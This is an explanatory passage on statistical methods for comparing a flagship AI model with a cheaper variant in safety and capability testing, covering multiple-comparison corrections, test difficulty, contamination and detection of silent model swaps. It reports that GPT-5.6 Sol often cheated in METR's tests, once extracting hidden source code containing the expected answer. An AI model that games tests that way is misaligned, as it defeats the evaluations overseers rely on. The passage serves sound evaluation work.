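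A tester who searches many results for a single success needs to correct for the number of tests. With 20 domains and no true differences, about one will appear significant at the 5 percent level by chance. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* uses it to check whether 4-bit models are at most 3 points worse than the top version. The 3-billion-parameter model passed easily, but the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models narrowly missed, with adjusted p-values of 0.051.

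Comparing every pair in a family of six models takes 15 comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's method to any number of models and tries it on six open models with 1,497 shared questions. Mandujano Reyes concludes that claims about which model ranks higher need both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons.

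### Tests that are too easy or too familiar

A very easy test will clear almost any variant. Suppose both models solve about 97 percent of 500 tasks, with ten solved only by the variant and eight only by the flagship. The variant's advantage is 0.4 points, and the upper limit on that advantage is 1.8, which is within a 2-point margin. But the variant could still be much more capable than the flagship, because a large difference can't appear when both scores are near the maximum. The same is true when both models fail nearly every task.

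A better test uses tasks that the flagship solves perhaps 20 to 80 percent of the time. Selecting tasks because the flagship failed them favors the variant, since the flagship will have failed some by bad luck. It is safer to choose tasks based on a third model's results or how long people take to solve them.

Some dangerous tasks are so hard that neither model ever succeeds. A score of zero still leaves uncertainty, and for n unrelated tasks the upper limit on the true success rate is

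$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

which is close to 3/n for large n. A variant that solves none of 100 tasks could therefore still have a success rate of up to about 3 percent. With only nine tasks, the limit is 28 percent.

A model may also have seen a public benchmark's questions or answers in training. If this raises the variant's score more than the flagship's, a safety team may run unnecessary tests and a buyer may choose a worse model than expected. If it raises the flagship's score more, it can hide a real advantage of the variant. Private or newly written tasks reduce this risk. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the US standards agency has started a program that withholds its test data from models until they are tested. A tester can also compare the gap between the two models' scores on an old public test with the gap on new tasks of the same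 kind. If the gaps differ a lot, the new tasks are better evidence.

### When the scoring rule matters more than the model

The result can also depend on what counts as success. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated unusually often, is an example. METR measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the result in three ways:

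| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR's highest figure is at least 24 times its lowest, though both come from the same runs of the same model. In the earlier backtest, the average gap between flagship and variant was 3.3 points on Epoch AI's index, which corresponds to a factor of only about 1.6 in task length, at 5 points per doubling. This conversion is rough, and METR doesn't consider any of its three figures robust, but the scoring rule clearly made far more difference than a typical gap between two tiers.

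Whether cheating counts as success also affects how Sol compares with other companies' models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that Sol's 11.3-hour result is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's. If cheating counted as success, Sol would be far ahead.

The way cheating is scored can reverse the order of a flagship and its variant. Suppose the flagship solves 70 percent of tasks honestly and another 10 percent by cheating, while the variant solves 72 percent honestly and 2 percent by cheating. The variant leads by 2 points if cheating counts as failure, but the flagship leads by 6 if it counts as success. A tester should choose the main scoring rule in advance, read samples of the runs to look for cheating, and report the results under the other rules too. If the conclusion changes with the rule, the comparison is inconclusive. Changing the prompts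 might help, since METR believes they can affect how often a model cheats.

Checking only whether a program finished without an error is a simpler scoring mistake, but it can be just as serious. In 127 of Wang and Huang's 357 usable runs, the model produced none of the files it was supposed to write. In 85 of those, the program still ended normally, so this check would have counted them as successes.

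### Checking that the model hasn't changed

A comparison may not be valid if the provider has changed one of the models without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) lists reasons a provider might do this, such as saving money with a quantized copy, switching to a lighter model at busy times, or blocking new jailbreaks. Models can also get worse by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's systems in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. The faults went unnoticed for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

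An ordinary capability test can easily miss that a provider is sending some of the flagship's requests to a weaker model. If 10 percent of requests go to a model that scores 15 points lower, the flagship's score falls by only 1.5 points. That drop would still make the variant look 1.5 points closer to the flagship than it is.

Chauvin and colleagues' method is much more sensitive, and it needs only the text that a model returns. It relies on prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice:

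1. Send many random prompts to the model, three times each, at the lowest temperature.
2. Keep the prompts that don't always produce the same first token.
3. Send each of these prompts many more times and record how often each token appears.
4. Repeat the third step later and compare the frequencies.

The method works because a low temperature magnifies small differences. If two tokens have equal logits, the model samples each half the time. Suppose a change to the model raises one logit by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the model will sample that token 50.2 percent of the time, and the change from 50 percent is almost impossible to detect. At 0.01 it will sample that token 73 percent of the time, and at 0.001 nearly always.

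Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 131 services from 34 providers. For most services, they found suitable prompts with fewer than 1,500 requests. Detecting changes cost about a thirtieth as much as with existing text-only methods. If a service also returns the probabilities of its tokens, a tester can compare those directly, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that only 23 percent of the services checked on one large marketplace returned them.

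These methods show that something has changed, but not whether the model has become less capable. A harmless software update can also affect near-ties. When one of these methods detects a change, the tester should repeat part of the capability test.

Finding out which model a provider is running is a different problem. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes LLMmap, which uses eight prompts to tell 42 model versions apart with over 95 percent accuracy. LLMmap can only recognize models it already has on record. A dishonest provider may also be able to fool such tests. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) describes GhostPrint, a method that trains a weaker model to imitate the characteristic answers of stronger ones.

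A test can also wrongly flag an honest provider, because a provider can change a model's style by adding its own instructions. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares which tools a model chooses to use instead of what it writes. This method caught every substitution in 630 pairs of models, but it wrongly flagged an honest provider 7 percent of the time when the provider had added instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026) is designed to detect providers that substitute another model for only some requests. It first adjusts for differences in temperature, then counts how many answers are still unusually improbable for the advertised model.

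As a simpler check, a buyer or safety team can alternate between the flagship and the variant during its own test, so that a busy period affects both, and run the same small set of prompts at the start, middle and end. NAAIMES also recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large discrepancy.

### When a light screen is enough

A light screen is a set of inexpensive automated tests run on both models. For a safety decision, it is enough if all of these are true:

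- The developer has fully tested the flagship itself, and the flagship stayed below the threshold with known room to spare.
- The variant has no new tools, design changes or training methods that are likely to raise the risk.
- In every relevant domain, with both models at their best, the upper limit of the variant's advantage is smaller than that room.
- The tests aren't too easy or too hard, and the result doesn't depend on how the tester counts cheating or refusals.

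The second condition resembles METR's reasoning about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. METR considered the model a low-risk improvement on earlier ones, partly because its design, training incentives and access had not changed in ways critical to risk. But METR still measured its time horizon, at 2 hours and 42 minutes.

A screening test can use fewer tasks when the flagship's score is further below the maximum. If the two models are equally capable and disagree on 14 percent of tasks, a test with a 10-point margin needs about 90 tasks per domain. A 5-point margin needs about 350, and a 2-point margin about 2,200.

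These numbers are based on the assumption that one point on the inexpensive test corresponds to one point on the dangerous-capability test. It may correspond to more, because scores rise faster with ability on some tests than on others. If other models have taken both tests, the tester can use their scores to estimate the ratio. If nobody knows how the two tests are related, or if any of the conditions isn't met, the developer should run the dangerous-capability tests on the variant itself, starting with the domain where the flagship came closest to the threshold.
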